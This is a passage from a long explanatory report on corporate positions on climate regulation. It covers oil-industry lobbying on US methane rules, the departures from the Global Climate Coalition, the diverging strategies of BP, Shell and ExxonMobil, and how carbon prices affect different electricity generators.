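That support was soon tested under the Biden administration, when Congress approved a fee of up to $1,500 a metric ton on excess methane emissions in 2022 and a 2024 EPA rule extended regulation to existing wells. In May 2024, the API and the American Exploration & Production Council (AXPC), a group of about 30 producers, petitioned the EPA to reconsider the rule, according to Harvard EELP (2026), an environmental law program.

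In August 2024 the AXPC prepared a 176-page packet for its board. Fieldnotes' *Here's the oil & gas industry's game plan if Republicans win big* reports that the packet included plans to kill the methane fee and weaken emissions rules. Common Dreams noted that the AXPC's members included ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips, which had both publicly supported federal methane regulation during Trump's first term.

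After Trump returned to office in 2025, Congress repealed the regulation that put the fee into effect. *How the Oil Industry Is Pushing EPA to 'Effectively Gut' Methane Rules* (Santarsiero, 2026) reports that the API still wanted the fee itself permanently removed from the law. The EPA also delayed many of the 2024 rule's deadlines by 18 months. The API praised the delay but added that "smart regulations are essential" to the industry's progress on methane, S&P Global reported.

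In April 2026, acting on industry petitions, the EPA loosened its requirements for vented gas and for flares, which burn off unwanted gas. Harvard EELP's *EPA Finalizes Weakened Standards for OOOO Rules* notes that the final version was weaker than the EPA had proposed. On October 27 the EPA proposed a larger revision. According to the EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it would end a program that lets certified outside monitors report very large leaks, and would allow more flaring of gas from oil wells. It would also create separate standards for different kinds of wells, possibly based on how much they produce.

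However, the industry did not ask the government to abandon regulation entirely. When the EPA proposed to end its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, the API, ExxonMobil and Shell objected, although industry groups had sued over tighter methane reporting under the same program. The EPA estimated that ending it would save oil and gas companies up to $256 million a year. Bloomberg Law's *Big Oil Urges Trump to Rethink Plan to End Emissions Reporting* (2025) reports that some companies still wanted to keep the program because they needed it to claim valuable tax credits and feared that losing it would hurt future gas sales to Europe and Asia.

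The API took a similar position on the endangerment finding, the EPA's 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health, which provided the legal basis for regulating them. In January 2026 the API's president supported repealing the finding for vehicles but not for power plants and other stationary sources, according to Reuters' *US oil lobby group backs repeal of key climate rule for vehicles* (2026). The Independent Petroleum Association of America, which represents many smaller producers, welcomed the repeal when it came in February. The repeal did not directly affect the methane rule, which has its own finding.

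The API has therefore kept its general endorsement of methane regulation while working to make the rules cheaper. Fieldnotes' *‘And Not Much More’* concludes that most companies want to keep some rules, but without strict requirements or meaningful outside monitoring. Fieldnotes is a watchdog critical of the industry, and several organizations it contacted disputed its description of their goals. But it quotes notes from a 2017 meeting of industry executives that describe a similar plan, in which the regulation would consist of voluntary measures "and not much more". This suggests that many companies sincerely want a weak rule and supported a strong one for strategic reasons.

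### Telling sincere from strategic support

Vormedal and Meckling mainly compare a company's position with its assets. This works well when companies differ as much as Exelon and AEP. But an outsider has to estimate a company's interest, and can easily overlook benefits that don't appear in its accounts. Judged by compliance costs alone, ExxonMobil's support for the methane rule would have looked strategic, but Drahos found that reputation gave some large companies a reason to want the rule.

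Lobbying on the details can reveal that a company is trying to make a rule ineffective while endorsing it. However, sincere supporters also ask for changes, because they have to comply with the rule. Even the Biden administration's EPA agreed to reconsider the flare and vented gas requirements after the industry petitioned.

A useful test of proposed changes to a rule is how much of the rule's effect would survive them. Associated Press' *Trump plans to loosen restrictions on methane emissions from oil drilling* (2026) reports that smaller wells produce 6 percent of the nation's oil and gas but account for up to half of the methane from its oil and gas fields. Exempting them could remove much of the rule's benefit, while changing how operators monitor a flame might remove almost none. This test can mislead if a trade association is asking for an exemption that only some of its members want.

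A company's behavior after the threat of regulation has gone is usually better evidence of whether it sincerely supports a rule than its endorsement under the threat. Suppose that 20 of 100 companies would gain from a rule and 80 would lose. Under a strong threat, all 20 winners and 60 of the losers endorse it, so only a quarter of the endorsements are sincere. After the threat fades, 10 winners and 4 losers still endorse it, so 10 of the 14 endorsements are sincere. But an observer would wrongly conclude that the 10 winners who went quiet had been insincere.

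Companies do go quiet for this reason. Some oil companies privately told the first Trump administration that they opposed the methane rollback but said nothing in public. Hyundai and Nissan supported weaker fuel economy standards in 2019, probably because they feared trade sanctions, although by 2021 their fleets were among the most efficient of any large carmaker's. The test also comes too late for a legislator who has to decide before the vote whether to rely on a company's support.

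Payments to trade associations are visible earlier. A company that endorses a rule while paying an association to fight it has at least put other goals ahead of the rule. But associations work on many issues, and a member that stays may be trying to change the group's position from within, as some oil companies told Drahos they were. Leaving is a clearer signal because the company gives up influence. Exelon and the California utility PG&E, both of which expected to profit from cap and trade, left the US Chamber of Commerce in 2009 over its opposition to greenhouse gas regulation.

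## Why companies left the Global Climate Coalition

Most of the large companies that left the Global Climate Coalition (GCC) in 1999 and 2000 kept opposing the Kyoto Protocol. They left mainly to stop being known as members, even though leaving a trade group means giving up some influence.

### Who left and when

| Company | Date of exit | Position on the Kyoto Protocol when it left |
|---|---|---|
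| BP | Probably October 1996 | Treaty not yet agreed |
| DuPont | 1996 or 1997 | Treaty probably not yet agreed |
| Shell | April 1998 | Supported its targets |
| Dow Chemical | By January 2000 | Unclear |
| Ford | December 6, 1999 | Opposed |
| DaimlerChrysler | January 2000 | Did not endorse it |
| Texaco | Late February 2000 | Opposed |
| Southern Company | By mid-March 2000 | No announced change |
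| General Motors | March 13, 2000 | Opposed |

Published accounts disagree about BP. Brulle dates its exit to October 1996, relying on a book by the environmental campaigner Jeremy Leggett. The same year appears in a business school case by van den Hove, Le Menestrel and de Bettignies (2001), *Should Business Influence the Science and Politics of Global Environmental Change?*, who interviewed people from oil companies and a former GCC chairman. However, Brown, in *The Rise and Fall of the Global Climate Coalition*, places the exit after May 19, 1997, when BP's chief executive, John Browne, called for precautionary action on climate change in a speech at Stanford University. The earlier date is more likely. BP seems to have left quietly, and most people noticed only after the speech. (Down To Earth's *A business group critical of the Kyoto Treaty loses yet another member* puts BP's exit in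 1998 and Shell's in 1997, apparently confusing the two.)

Brown also writes that DuPont left before BP, while the Climate Investigations Center says BP started the exodus. Both could be nearly right if DuPont left between October 1996 and the middle of 1997.

The center counts nine departures from 1996 to 2000, including two carmakers and one chemical company, but this is too low because press reports from the time name three carmakers and two chemical companies. DeSmog's *Global Climate Coalition (GCC)* also lists the electricity company American Electric Power but gives no reliable date for its departure.

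BP left in October 1996, when a binding treaty still looked likely. The United States had announced its support for one three months earlier, so BP can't have left because it thought the fight against a treaty was over. Brulle connects BP's exit to the GCC's insistence that the science was too uncertain, which had become hard to defend after the failed attack on Santer.

### What the companies said

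Shell belonged to the GCC through its American unit, Shell Oil. This became awkward after the Kyoto conference because the Shell group supported the treaty's targets and the GCC rejected them. On April 21, 1998, the senior Shell executive Mark Moody-Stuart announced that the differences were "irreconcilable" and that Shell would not renew its subscription. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Shell withdraws from Global Climate Coalition* (1998), Shell had talked to Exxon, its partner in many joint ventures, and did not expect the exit to harm their relationship.

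Shell had also been under pressure in Europe. In 1995 it faced protests over human rights in Nigeria and over the disposal of the Brent Spar, an old oil storage buoy. Activists in devil costumes protested Shell's GCC membership at its shareholder meeting in May 1997, according to Grist. In 1998, Green members of the European Parliament unsuccessfully proposed naming hurricanes after the GCC's members.

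A Ford spokesman said that membership had become "something of an impediment" to credibly achieving the company's environmental objectives (Bradsher 1999, *Ford Announces Its Withdrawal From Global Climate Coalition*). The new chairman, William Clay Ford Jr., had long been active in environmental causes and wanted the company to lead what he called a "clean revolution". At the time, the GCC's website was promoting an article titled "A warmer world may not be bad", according to the environmental news site edie.

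Ford still opposed the Kyoto Protocol because the treaty largely exempted developing countries. The Global Climate Coalition (1999) said its position and Ford's "remain identical" and blamed Ford's decision to leave on misinformation from "fringe environmental groups such as Ozone Action". Ozone Action, a campaign group in Washington, had been pressing companies to leave the coalition.

The next companies gave similar reasons. DaimlerChrysler cited the growing evidence of warming and said it preferred to speak for itself or through broader business organizations. Texaco used almost the same words, and its spokesperson said the company still agreed with the GCC about the treaty. Texaco added in its letter to the GCC that the climate debate went well beyond the US economy, according to Upstream's *Texaco quits anti-Kyoto lobby group* (2000). CorpWatch's *USA* reports that General Motors said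 it was taking "more of a global focus" but that its position had not changed.

### How one exit makes it harder to stay

A company lost little by leaving the GCC. If the Senate refused to ratify the treaty, former members would benefit as much as current ones. Many would still be represented in the GCC through their trade associations. A company could therefore improve its image by leaving and still benefit from the remaining members' lobbying.

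The companies that left first had the most to gain. An executive at the French oil company TotalFinaElf, which had never joined, told van den Hove and colleagues that some companies had gained great publicity by leaving conspicuously. Even William O'Keefe, the GCC's former chairman, called BP's change of position good marketing because it set the company apart from its competitors.

Each exit made membership look worse for the companies that remained. While all the large carmakers belonged, any of them could describe the GCC as an ordinary industry group. Once Ford said that membership was hurting its credibility, General Motors had to explain why it was staying. Campaigners also had fewer well-known members to criticize, so each remaining one could expect more of their attention.

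Suppose a campaign against a coalition does $12 million of reputational damage a year, split equally among six famous member brands, and each brand values membership at $2.5 million a year. Each suffers $2 million of damage, so all six stay. If one leaves because it has a new chairman, the damage to each of the others rises to $2.4 million, which is still less than membership is worth to them. If a second leaves because of protests in Europe, the damage rises to $3 million each, and the remaining four would all be better off leaving. The last brand left would stay only if it valued membership at more than $12 million a year.

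A company stays when the value of membership to it, *b*, is greater than its share of the damage to reputations, *R*/*n*, where *R* is the total damage and *n* is the number of brands sharing it. This assumes that campaigners keep up the same total pressure after each success.

The exits from the GCC roughly fit this pattern. Only a few well-known companies left in the three years after October 1996, and then five left in less than four months. By then, according to Dunn's *Fossil fuel coalition is burning out*, the GCC had no carmakers and just two oil producers among its members. Southern Company fits the pattern less well, since most of its household customers could not choose another electricity supplier.

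### Why American companies took longer

Bradsher attributes the earlier exits of BP and Shell to criticism from environmental groups in Europe, where the public was more concerned about warming than Americans were. Opposing the treaty caused little embarrassment in the United States, because the Senate had voted 95 to 0 for conditions that the treaty did not meet.

American companies also had closer ties to the GCC. BP and Shell were general members, while Ford sat on the board and was the first board member to leave. Ford's previous chairman, Alexander Trotman, had met President Clinton in October 1997 to argue against a treaty and then denounced the administration's position outside the White House. A new chairman took over at the beginning of 1999, but Ford did not withdraw until December.

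Brulle says that shareholder resolutions and Ozone Action's campaign pushed most of the major oil and car companies out. But the resolutions won few votes. In 1999 one asked Exxon and Mobil to report on their response to global warming and the liabilities shareholders might face. It won 5.4 percent of the vote at Exxon and 5.18 percent at Mobil. Exxon did not leave the GCC, and one of its managers, Brian Flannery, later told van den Hove and colleagues that its climate position had not affected its business. Resolutions probably had more effect through publicity than through votes, and publicity mattered more to companies that were promoting their environmental records.

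DuPont left the GCC at least two years before Ford, which a GCC spokesman called the first American company to leave. Brown reports that by 2000 DuPont had cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 45 percent from the 1990 level, so a limit like Kyoto's would probably have cost it less than it would have cost most members. That may have made leaving easier, although DuPont's own explanation is not known.

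### The GCC's last two years

After General Motors left in March 2000, the GCC announced that its members would all be trade associations, not individual companies. Its executive director, Glenn Kelly, described this as part of a long-term plan to focus the debate on the treaty and on technological alternatives to it. The GCC said that it would still represent nearly every sector of the economy, including farming, mining, electricity and small business, edie reported.

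Brown called the change a "thinly veiled effort" to hide the loss of so many important members. It also meant that campaigners could no longer shame a company into leaving, because no company belonged directly, while the associations that companies paid for could continue the work.

The smaller GCC kept lobbying. Kelly testified to Congress about the Kyoto Protocol in September 2000, and in July 2001 the GCC submitted a statement against a Senate bill on power plant emissions. By then President Bush had rejected the treaty, and the GCC became inactive that summer. It spent around $550,000 that year, about a quarter of its 1997 peak.

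Brulle dates the announcement that the GCC had disbanded to January 29, 2002. DeSmog lists an article headed "RIP: Global Climate Coalition" from four days earlier, so the news may have come out before then. In a closing statement that DeSmog quotes, the GCC said it had "served its purpose" by helping to bring about a new national climate policy.

### Did it fall apart or win?

In July 2000, Brown thought the defections had ended the GCC's dominance and cleared the way for American leadership on climate change, but eight months later Bush withdrew from the treaty. Grist, by contrast, says the GCC disbanded because it had accomplished its mission.

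The order of events supports Grist's account. The GCC kept operating for more than a year after its carmakers left, and became inactive only after it had got what it wanted. Most of the companies that left in 1999 and 2000 still agreed with it about the treaty, so their exits did not create a business lobby for ratification. The GCC's claim that it had succeeded was largely true of its main goal, whoever deserved the credit, although any organization that is closing has reason to make such a claim.

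Some companies may also have left because the coalition had succeeded. A GCC official told Brulle that after Kyoto many American companies thought the treaty would never be ratified and "turned their attention elsewhere". In the earlier example, if membership becomes worth only $1.5 million a year because the treaty seems unlikely to be ratified, all six brands would leave even if none had defected first. This could help explain the American exits, but not BP's, which came before the Senate vote and the Kyoto conference.

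The defections help explain why nobody kept the GCC going. Congress was still considering limits on power plants in 2001, and a coalition with rich corporate members might have continued in order to oppose them. But the trade associations in the GCC could fight such bills without it. DeSmog notes that the American Petroleum Institute (API) and the National Association of Manufacturers went on lobbying against emission cuts.

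### Where the leavers went

BP, Shell and DuPont joined the Business Environmental Leadership Council, a group of 21 companies that the Pew Center on Global Climate Change brought together. The council's members accepted that enough was known about climate change to justify action, and each had to have its own program for reducing emissions. None of the five companies that left the coalition between December 1999 and March 2000 had joined the council or a similar group when Dunn wrote about their exits.

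Some companies later joined the US Climate Action Partnership, a group of businesses and environmental organizations launched in 2007 to ask for mandatory national limits on emissions. By 2010 its members included Ford, General Motors and Chrysler, according to Terra Daily. *Three Firms Quit Climate Lobby* (Lorinc, 2010) reports that BP America, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left in February of that year because they disliked the direction of climate legislation, particularly its concessions to coal. BP said it could pursue its concerns better on its own, much as Texaco had said when it left the GCC. Shell stayed in the partnership but later left the Corporate Leaders Group on Climate Change, another group favoring climate action, which it had helped to found. *Shell leaves Corporate Leaders Group on Climate Change* (Cuff) links that exit to concerns about Shell's drilling in the Arctic.

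A company could leave the GCC and still belong to other groups that opposed climate policy. BP stayed in the API but prohibited it from spending BP's dues on work against climate policy. Such a restriction may change very little, because the association can use other members' dues for that work. For example, if an association collects $100 million in dues, $10 million of it from one company, and spends $5 million fighting climate policy, it can take the $5 million from the other $90 million.

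Until March 2015, BP also supported the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that critics accused of denying climate change (Fortune, 2015). Shell left a refiners' association over climate policy in 2019 but stayed in the API and the US Chamber of Commerce despite "some misalignment", saying it would try to change their positions from within (Mufson, 2019, *Shell Quits Trade Group Over Climate-Change Positions*). Carbon Brief's *BP withdraws from industry groups, citing climate disagreements* reports that BP left three American trade groups a year later, including the same refiners' association, but also stayed in the API.

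## Why European and American oil companies took different paths

BP's chief executive, John Browne, explained the company's new position on climate change in a speech at Stanford in May 1997 (Browne 1997, *Climate Change Speech*). He accepted that large uncertainties remained, but argued that the time to consider climate policy was when the danger "cannot be discounted" and society takes it seriously, and that BP had reached that point.

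Others in the industry were shocked. "He's out of the church," an unnamed industry figure said of Browne in the Los Angeles Times' *Oil Executive Breaks With Industry*. In *A fractured future*, Browne (2013) recalled other chief executives asking whether he had "lost the plot". He attributed the church remark to the American Petroleum Institute.

BP's promises were more modest than this reaction suggests. The company said it would control its own emissions, support research, join projects to cut emissions abroad and expand its solar business, which had a tenth of the world market. By Browne's figures, BP's operations released about 9 million metric tons of carbon a year, or about 95 million including the fuel its customers burned. The promise to control its own emissions therefore left out more than 90 percent of that total. Browne rejected any sudden restriction on fossil fuels and described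 alternative energy as an addition to oil and gas. He also expected world oil demand to grow from 73 million barrels a day to more than 85 million within ten years, which he said would be very profitable for efficient companies.

Shell came to support the Kyoto Protocol within about a year. Exxon kept fighting it, and Chevron staff helped draft the American Petroleum Institute's 1998 plan against it. These companies sold much the same products in the same world market, so they would be expected to take similar positions if only what they owned mattered.

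### Were their assets different?

Skjærseth and Skodvin (2003), in *Climate change and the oil industry*, tested several explanations for why ExxonMobil, Shell and Norway's Statoil (now Equinor) took different paths. They looked at whether each company accepted the problem, supported the Kyoto Protocol, set targets for its own emissions and moved into other kinds of energy. Shell did all four. ExxonMobil accepted climate change only as a "legitimate concern" and did none of the other three. Statoil was in between.

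If assets explain the difference, ExxonMobil should have owned more carbon-intensive fuels than the European companies did. Burning natural gas releases less carbon dioxide than burning oil for the same energy, so a company with more gas would lose less from a limit on emissions.

| Reserves in 2000 | Oil (billion barrels) | Gas (billion barrels of oil equivalent) | Gas as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
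| **ExxonMobil** | 11.6 | 9.7 | 46% |
| **Shell** | 8.8 | 8.8 | 50% |
| **Statoil** | 1.5 | 1.4 | 48% |

The difference fits this explanation but is very small. Gas releases roughly a quarter less carbon dioxide than oil per unit of energy, so burning all of Shell's reserves would have released only 1 or 2 percent less for the same energy than burning all of ExxonMobil's. Gas was a slightly larger share of ExxonMobil's current production than of Shell's. Statoil's reserves were 58 percent gas, including the Norwegian state's oil and gas holdings, which it managed, yet it did less about climate change than Shell.

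Coal production does not explain why the companies diverged either. In 1999 Shell produced 17.1 million metric tons of coal and ExxonMobil 16.9 million. Shell sold its coal business in 2000, after it had changed its position, so Skjærseth and Skodvin treat the sale as a result of the new strategy.

In *Beauty and the Beast*, Rowlands (2000) compared Exxon with BP and concluded that their interests, management structures and nationalities all mattered to some degree. According to Skjærseth and Skodvin, he found that neither the companies' mix of fuels nor their existing renewable businesses adequately explained the difference.

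### Company history and leadership

ExxonMobil and Shell had both tried renewable energy before. ExxonMobil said it had invested about $500 million, mostly in the 1980s, and its officials said the failure of that investment was a main reason for staying out of renewables. Shell had also lost money on renewables in the 1970s and 1980s, but it went back to them. Past losses can't explain these opposite decisions unless something else affected how each company interpreted them.

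In *Winds of change*, Kolk and Levy (2001) put more weight on profits, corporate structure and in-house climate scientists. Exxon's average return on capital was about 3 percent higher than Shell's in the 1990s, and a company doing well from oil has less reason to look for another business. Skjærseth and Skodvin reply that low profits can also discourage such a move, because a less profitable company can less easily afford investments that take years to pay off.

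The effect of having in-house climate scientists is also hard to predict. Exxon had employed them since the early 1980s, while Shell relied more on outside experts. In-house experts may make a company more confident in disputing the IPCC's conclusions. But Exxon's scientists had projected about as much warming as other scientists, so their work gave the company's leaders little reason to doubt those conclusions.

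A damaged reputation might have made a company more cautious. Shell had suffered from protests over Nigeria and the Brent Spar, but Exxon had caused the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, which cost it $3.5 billion. Exxon responded with stricter tanker routines and more training, and its climate policy stayed the same. (Exxon also owned part of the Brent Spar, but Greenpeace targeted only Shell, which operated it.)

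Shell had a long tradition of writing scenarios, or detailed stories about possible futures. In one from 1998, the European Union ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the United States did not, and angry protesters turned on oil companies. In the only comparable Exxon scenario that Skjærseth and Skodvin found, from 1991, the company predicted that the world would still run mostly on fossil fuels in 2010. Both scenarios were largely right. Shell's planners were watching governments and public opinion, while Exxon's focused on energy demand.

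The chief executives' personalities may have mattered too. Browne took a public risk that few others would have taken. Lee Raymond of Exxon disliked government intervention and reportedly described European suggestions that Americans drive smaller cars as neo-colonialism. If leaders decide a company's position, that position should change when they leave. Browne left BP in 2007, and the company closed its solar business in 2011. Raymond retired at the end of 2005, and Exxon's public statements on climate change became milder.

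Shell is hard to explain by leadership. A committee of managing directors ran the company and its chairman changed about every five years, yet it moved almost as early as BP. Leadership therefore seems to explain why BP went first better than it explains why European companies in general moved before American ones.

### Home-country politics

Skjærseth and Skodvin found that politics in the companies' home countries better explained their different paths. They expected a company to accept climate policy more readily if the public in its home country wanted such a policy, the government provided one, and officials and industry were used to settling their differences through negotiation.

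Shell was based mainly in the Netherlands. In 1995, 60 percent of Dutch people said they would pay more for environmentally friendly products, and over 40 percent said they would pay higher taxes for a better environment. The government set a target for renewable energy that year and negotiated efficiency agreements with industry under the threat of taxes. Shell used the country as a test market for clean energy.

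Americans worried more about local pollution than about global warming. In a 2000 survey, 72 percent worried "a great deal" about polluted drinking water and 40 percent about global warming, which ranked tenth of 11 environmental problems. The Dutch and American surveys asked different questions, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Federal climate programs were voluntary, and industry had defeated the Clinton administration's proposed energy tax in Congress.

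Norway was harder to classify. The share of Norwegians who considered energy and the environment the most important political issue fell from 37 percent in 1989 to 7 percent in 1993. The government taxed carbon dioxide from offshore oil production but did little to encourage renewables. Statoil's position was also mixed. State ownership alone did not make the company agree with the government, whose carbon dioxide tax it had opposed.

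All three companies fit the prediction, but three cases cannot show which of the many differences between these countries mattered. Other companies fit less well. *The oil industry and climate change* (Van den Hove, Le Menestrel and de Bettignies, 2002) described the strategy of the French company TotalFinaElf (now TotalEnergies) as "wait and see". Texaco was American, but Kolk and Levy found that it had begun to move in the same direction as BP and Shell.

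The timing is also a problem. Dutch public involvement in the issue peaked around 1992 and Dutch policy developed gradually through the decade, but Shell was still trying to prevent limits on emissions in 1996 and then changed its position within about two years. Eighteen days before Browne's speech, Britain elected a Labour government that promised action on climate change, but BP had probably left the GCC the previous October.

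### Who could still stop the treaty

Skjærseth and Skodvin attribute the timing to whether the companies could still block the Kyoto Protocol. After the Senate's 95–0 vote in July 1997, ExxonMobil believed the United States would never ratify it, and the researchers found no sign that the company had a plan in case it did. European companies had less influence over their governments' climate policy, and after Kyoto the European Union was determined to ratify. It soon proposed to expand renewable energy and create a market in emission permits. Shell set up a renewables division and an internal permit market around the same time.

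This fits the earlier formula for strategic support, in which a company's position depends partly on how likely it thinks a strict rule is. BP's example may also have influenced Shell.

But the companies also sold abroad. ExxonMobil had a large business in Europe, where campaigners started a boycott of its Esso filling stations in 2001. That November, around 3,000 people protested at more than 300 British stations. A survey commissioned by Greenpeace in 2002 found that a significant number of British drivers had switched to other brands, though Esso denied that its business had suffered. ExxonMobil did not change its position. Shell was more exposed to pressure in Europe, since in 1998 it sold more than twice as much fuel and other petroleum products there as in the United States, while ExxonMobil sold more gasoline at home.

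Commercial interest and politics are hard to separate here. Where a company sells its products is part of its commercial interest, but it mattered in this case because European and American voters and governments wanted different things.

### What the companies did with their money

A company can accept the case for climate policy and still invest almost everything in oil and gas. In *Transition, hedge, or resist?*, Green, Hadden and colleagues (2021) compared the political positions of large investor-owned oil companies with their behavior from 2004 to 2019. The 2035 Initiative's *Oil companies aren’t cleaning up their act fast enough on climate* describes their data. The researchers measured positions by analyzing 16.1 million words from 1,747 calls with investors at ten companies, and behavior by emissions, gas flaring, energy efficiency, the balance of oil and gas, commitments to new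 production and low-carbon investment deals.

Companies' statements to investors were a poor guide to their actions, and no company moved away from fossil fuels during those years. Even the most ambitious, such as Shell and Equinor, were only "hedging", which Green and colleagues use to mean making small investments in other energy to reduce risk. (Meckling used the word to mean supporting an unwanted rule.) BP and Shell opposed climate policy less than Exxon and Chevron did, but Italy's Eni and Spain's Repsol did not fit this pattern of difference between European and American companies.

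The companies that had made more progress tended to be based in, or sell to, places with stricter environmental rules. They also had smaller refining businesses. (The 2035 Initiative's summary reverses the finding about strict rules, apparently by mistake.) The finding about rules supports the political explanation. The finding about refining suggests that assets mattered too, since climate policy could force a refinery's owner to make expensive changes or write it off. Neither finding shows what would happen if a company moved to another country.

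The study also found that the companies became less hostile to climate policy between 2010 and 2018. In a 2002 article, *Strategic Responses to Global Climate Change*, Levy and Kolk argued that national politics and company history had shaped the companies' first reactions. They expected the companies' positions to converge somewhat as the issue matured, because the companies belonged to one global industry and followed the same negotiations.

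### The return to oil and gas

In 2020 the pandemic sharply reduced demand for oil, and several European companies announced plans that went beyond hedging. BP had the most ambitious plan, which was to produce 40 percent less oil and gas in 2030 than in 2019 and to increase its low-carbon investment tenfold, to about $5 billion a year. Shell said in early 2021 that its oil production had already peaked and would fall by 1–2 percent a year. Exxon and Chevron planned no such cuts.

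Within five years, the European companies had abandoned or weakened many of these plans.

| Company | Plan in 2020–2021 | More recent plan | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **BP** | Cut oil and gas output by 40% by 2030 | Produce 2.3–2.5 million barrels a day in 2030, compared with about 1.5 million in the 2020 plan | $13–15 billion a year, about $10 billion of it in oil and gas (February 2025) |
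| **Shell** | Let oil output fall by 1–2% a year | Keep oil output steady and sell more liquefied gas | $20–22 billion a year (March 2025) |
| **TotalEnergies** | Expand gas and electricity and sell less oil | Increase oil and gas output by about 3% a year, while still expanding electricity | $15–17 billion a year, about $4 billion of it low-carbon (September 2025) |
| **Chevron** | No planned cut | Increase output by 2–3% a year | $18–19 billion in 2026 |
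| **ExxonMobil** | No planned cut | Produce 5 million barrels a day in 2027 | $28–30 billion in 2027 |

BP abandoned its planned cut in oil and gas production in two stages. In February 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices and oil profits, it reduced the cut from 40 to 25 percent. Bernard Looney, the chief executive who announced this, had also set the original target, so a change of leader cannot explain the reduction. In February 2025 his successor, Murray Auchincloss, dropped the cut altogether and reduced planned spending on the energy transition by more than $5 billion a year, to $1.5–2 billion. BP's shares had done worse than those of its rivals, and the activist investor Elliott had recently bought a large stake.

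In June 2023, Shell dropped its plan to reduce oil output, and the following March it weakened its emissions targets. By then it had moved its headquarters from The Hague to London, saying it wanted a simpler share structure. TotalEnergies had less to reverse because it had always planned to sell more gas, and it kept a larger electricity business than BP or Shell.

ExxonMobil is expanding faster. Its target for 2027 is about 10 percent above its 2026 output, according to EconoTimes' *ExxonMobil Targets 5 Million Barrels of Oil Equivalent a Day in 2027* (2026). About 40 percent of the 2027 total would come from the Permian Basin in Texas and New Mexico. Permian Basin Oil and Gas Magazine's *ExxonMobil forecasts double production in Permian by 2030 from 2024* (2025) reports that the company expects 2.5 million barrels a day from the basin by 2030.

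*埃克森美孚2027增长战略 产量500万桶200亿回购* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, reports that ExxonMobil plans to expand carbon capture and storage by 20 percent and spend $20 billion buying back its own shares. A second CFi.CN article, from December 2026, reports that the company's Permian and Guyana projects break even below $35 a barrel, when oil was selling for nearly $95. At those prices, it is hard for a wind or solar farm to compete with a new oil project.

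### Interest or political setting?

Differing interests do not seem to explain why BP and Shell split from Exxon and accepted climate policy in 1997. Their reserves were nearly the same as Exxon's, and by 2019 neither had moved away from oil and gas. Vormedal and Meckling suggest that a company may start to support climate policy sincerely when it earns most of its profits from clean assets, or expects to. None of the five companies has come close to earning most of its profits that way.

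The political setting better explains the original split. European companies expected limits on emissions and wanted to influence them, while Exxon had good reason to think it could prevent them. Company-level factors affected which companies moved first and how far, which is why BP led, TotalFinaElf waited and Texaco moved earlier than Exxon.

Politics explains the return to oil and gas less well. The European Union kept its permit market and most of its other climate rules through 2025, yet BP and Shell still cut back their plans. The biggest changes were in the profit they could expect from oil and gas compared with renewables, and in their shareholders' patience. The European setting had changed what the companies supported in public, but it had not made clean energy as profitable as oil.

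Levy and Kolk were therefore right about convergence, but it went in two directions. ExxonMobil and Chevron moved toward the European companies in their public statements, acknowledging the risk of climate change and expressing support for the Paris Agreement. BP and Shell moved back toward the American companies in how they invested. BP's planned transition spending is now about 12 percent of its total investment. ExxonMobil said in December 2025 that it would put about $20 billion, also roughly 12 percent of its planned spending, into lower-emission projects from 2025 to 2030. The two companies count different things, since much of ExxonMobil's money is for carbon capture and cutting its own emissions. TotalEnergies remains an exception, with about a quarter of its investment going to low-carbon energy.

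## Conflicts among coal, oil, gas and electricity companies

BP, Shell and Exxon disagreed about the Kyoto Protocol even though they sold much the same fuels. Electricity companies compete for the same customers using different fuels, so a price on carbon raises some companies' costs much more than others'.

### What a carbon price does to each fuel

A typical coal plant emits about 1 metric ton of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of electricity, and an efficient gas plant about 0.4 tons. At a carbon price of $50 a ton, the coal plant pays $50 per megawatt-hour, the gas plant pays $20, and nuclear and hydroelectric plants pay nothing.

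Each owner's profit also depends on how much the price of electricity rises. In a competitive wholesale market, the most expensive plant needed to meet demand sets the price for every plant. Suppose that plant burns gas, so the price rises from $40 to $60.

| Dollars per megawatt-hour | Running cost before | Profit before | Running cost after | Profit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coal** | 25 | 15 | 75 | −15 |
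| **Gas** | 40 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| **Nuclear** | 10 | 30 | 10 | 50 |

The coal plant's owner would close it rather than lose $15 on every megawatt-hour, and gas plants would replace its output. If there were too few gas plants to replace it, the coal plant would have to keep running and the price would rise to $75. The gas plant would then earn $15 per megawatt-hour and the nuclear plant $65. In general, an owner's profit per megawatt-hour changes by Δ*p* − *t* × *e*, where Δ*p* is the rise in the price of electricity, *t* is the carbon price and *e* is the plant's emissions per megawatt-hour.

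A carbon price of $50 per ton would help gas compete with coal, but it would also give nuclear, hydroelectric and wind power an advantage of $20 per megawatt-hour over gas. A gas company's interest therefore depends on whether its main rival is dirtier or cleaner than gas. Oil is mostly outside this contest because American power plants burn very little of it. Burning a barrel of oil releases roughly 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide, so the same carbon price would add about $20 to the cost of a barrel, and drivers would pay most of that.

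State commissions set the rates of many American utilities high enough to cover approved costs and a return on what they invest. For a utility of this kind that generates 10 million megawatt-hours a year from coal, the carbon price would cost $500 million. If the commission let it recover 95 percent of that from customers, its shareholders would lose only $25 million. An independent company with the same plants, selling at the market prices in the table, would close them and lose its whole profit of $150 million. The utility therefore has less reason to resist the carbon price, though its customers have more. It may even gain if it can replace its coal plants with new ones that earn a return.

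### Supporting a rule that costs rivals more

In *The Enemy of My Enemy*, the political scientist Amanda Kennard explains why a company might want a rule that raises its own costs. In her model, two companies sell the same product. Each first promises campaign contributions to a policymaker, with the amount depending on how strict the rule is. The policymaker weighs this money against her own view of the best policy and sets the rule. The companies then decide how much to produce. The rule costs less for a company with more "green capital", Kennard's term for any advantage in complying, such as newer equipment or a contract for clean power.

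In the simplest version, each company's profit is (*a* + *k* − 2*c*)²/9, where *a* is the size of the market, *c* is what the rule adds to the company's cost per unit and *k* is what it adds to its rival's. A company gains from the rule only if *k* is more than twice *c*. If *k* is smaller, the company wins too few of its rival's customers to make up for its own higher costs.

The gas plant passes this test, because the carbon price costs the coal plant $50 and the gas plant $20. If *a* is 200, both companies start with a profit of 4,444. The carbon price raises the gas company's profit to 4,900 and cuts the coal company's to 1,600. If the gas plant emitted 0.6 tons instead of 0.4, the gas company would pay $30 and its profit would fall to 4,011, so both companies would oppose the carbon price.

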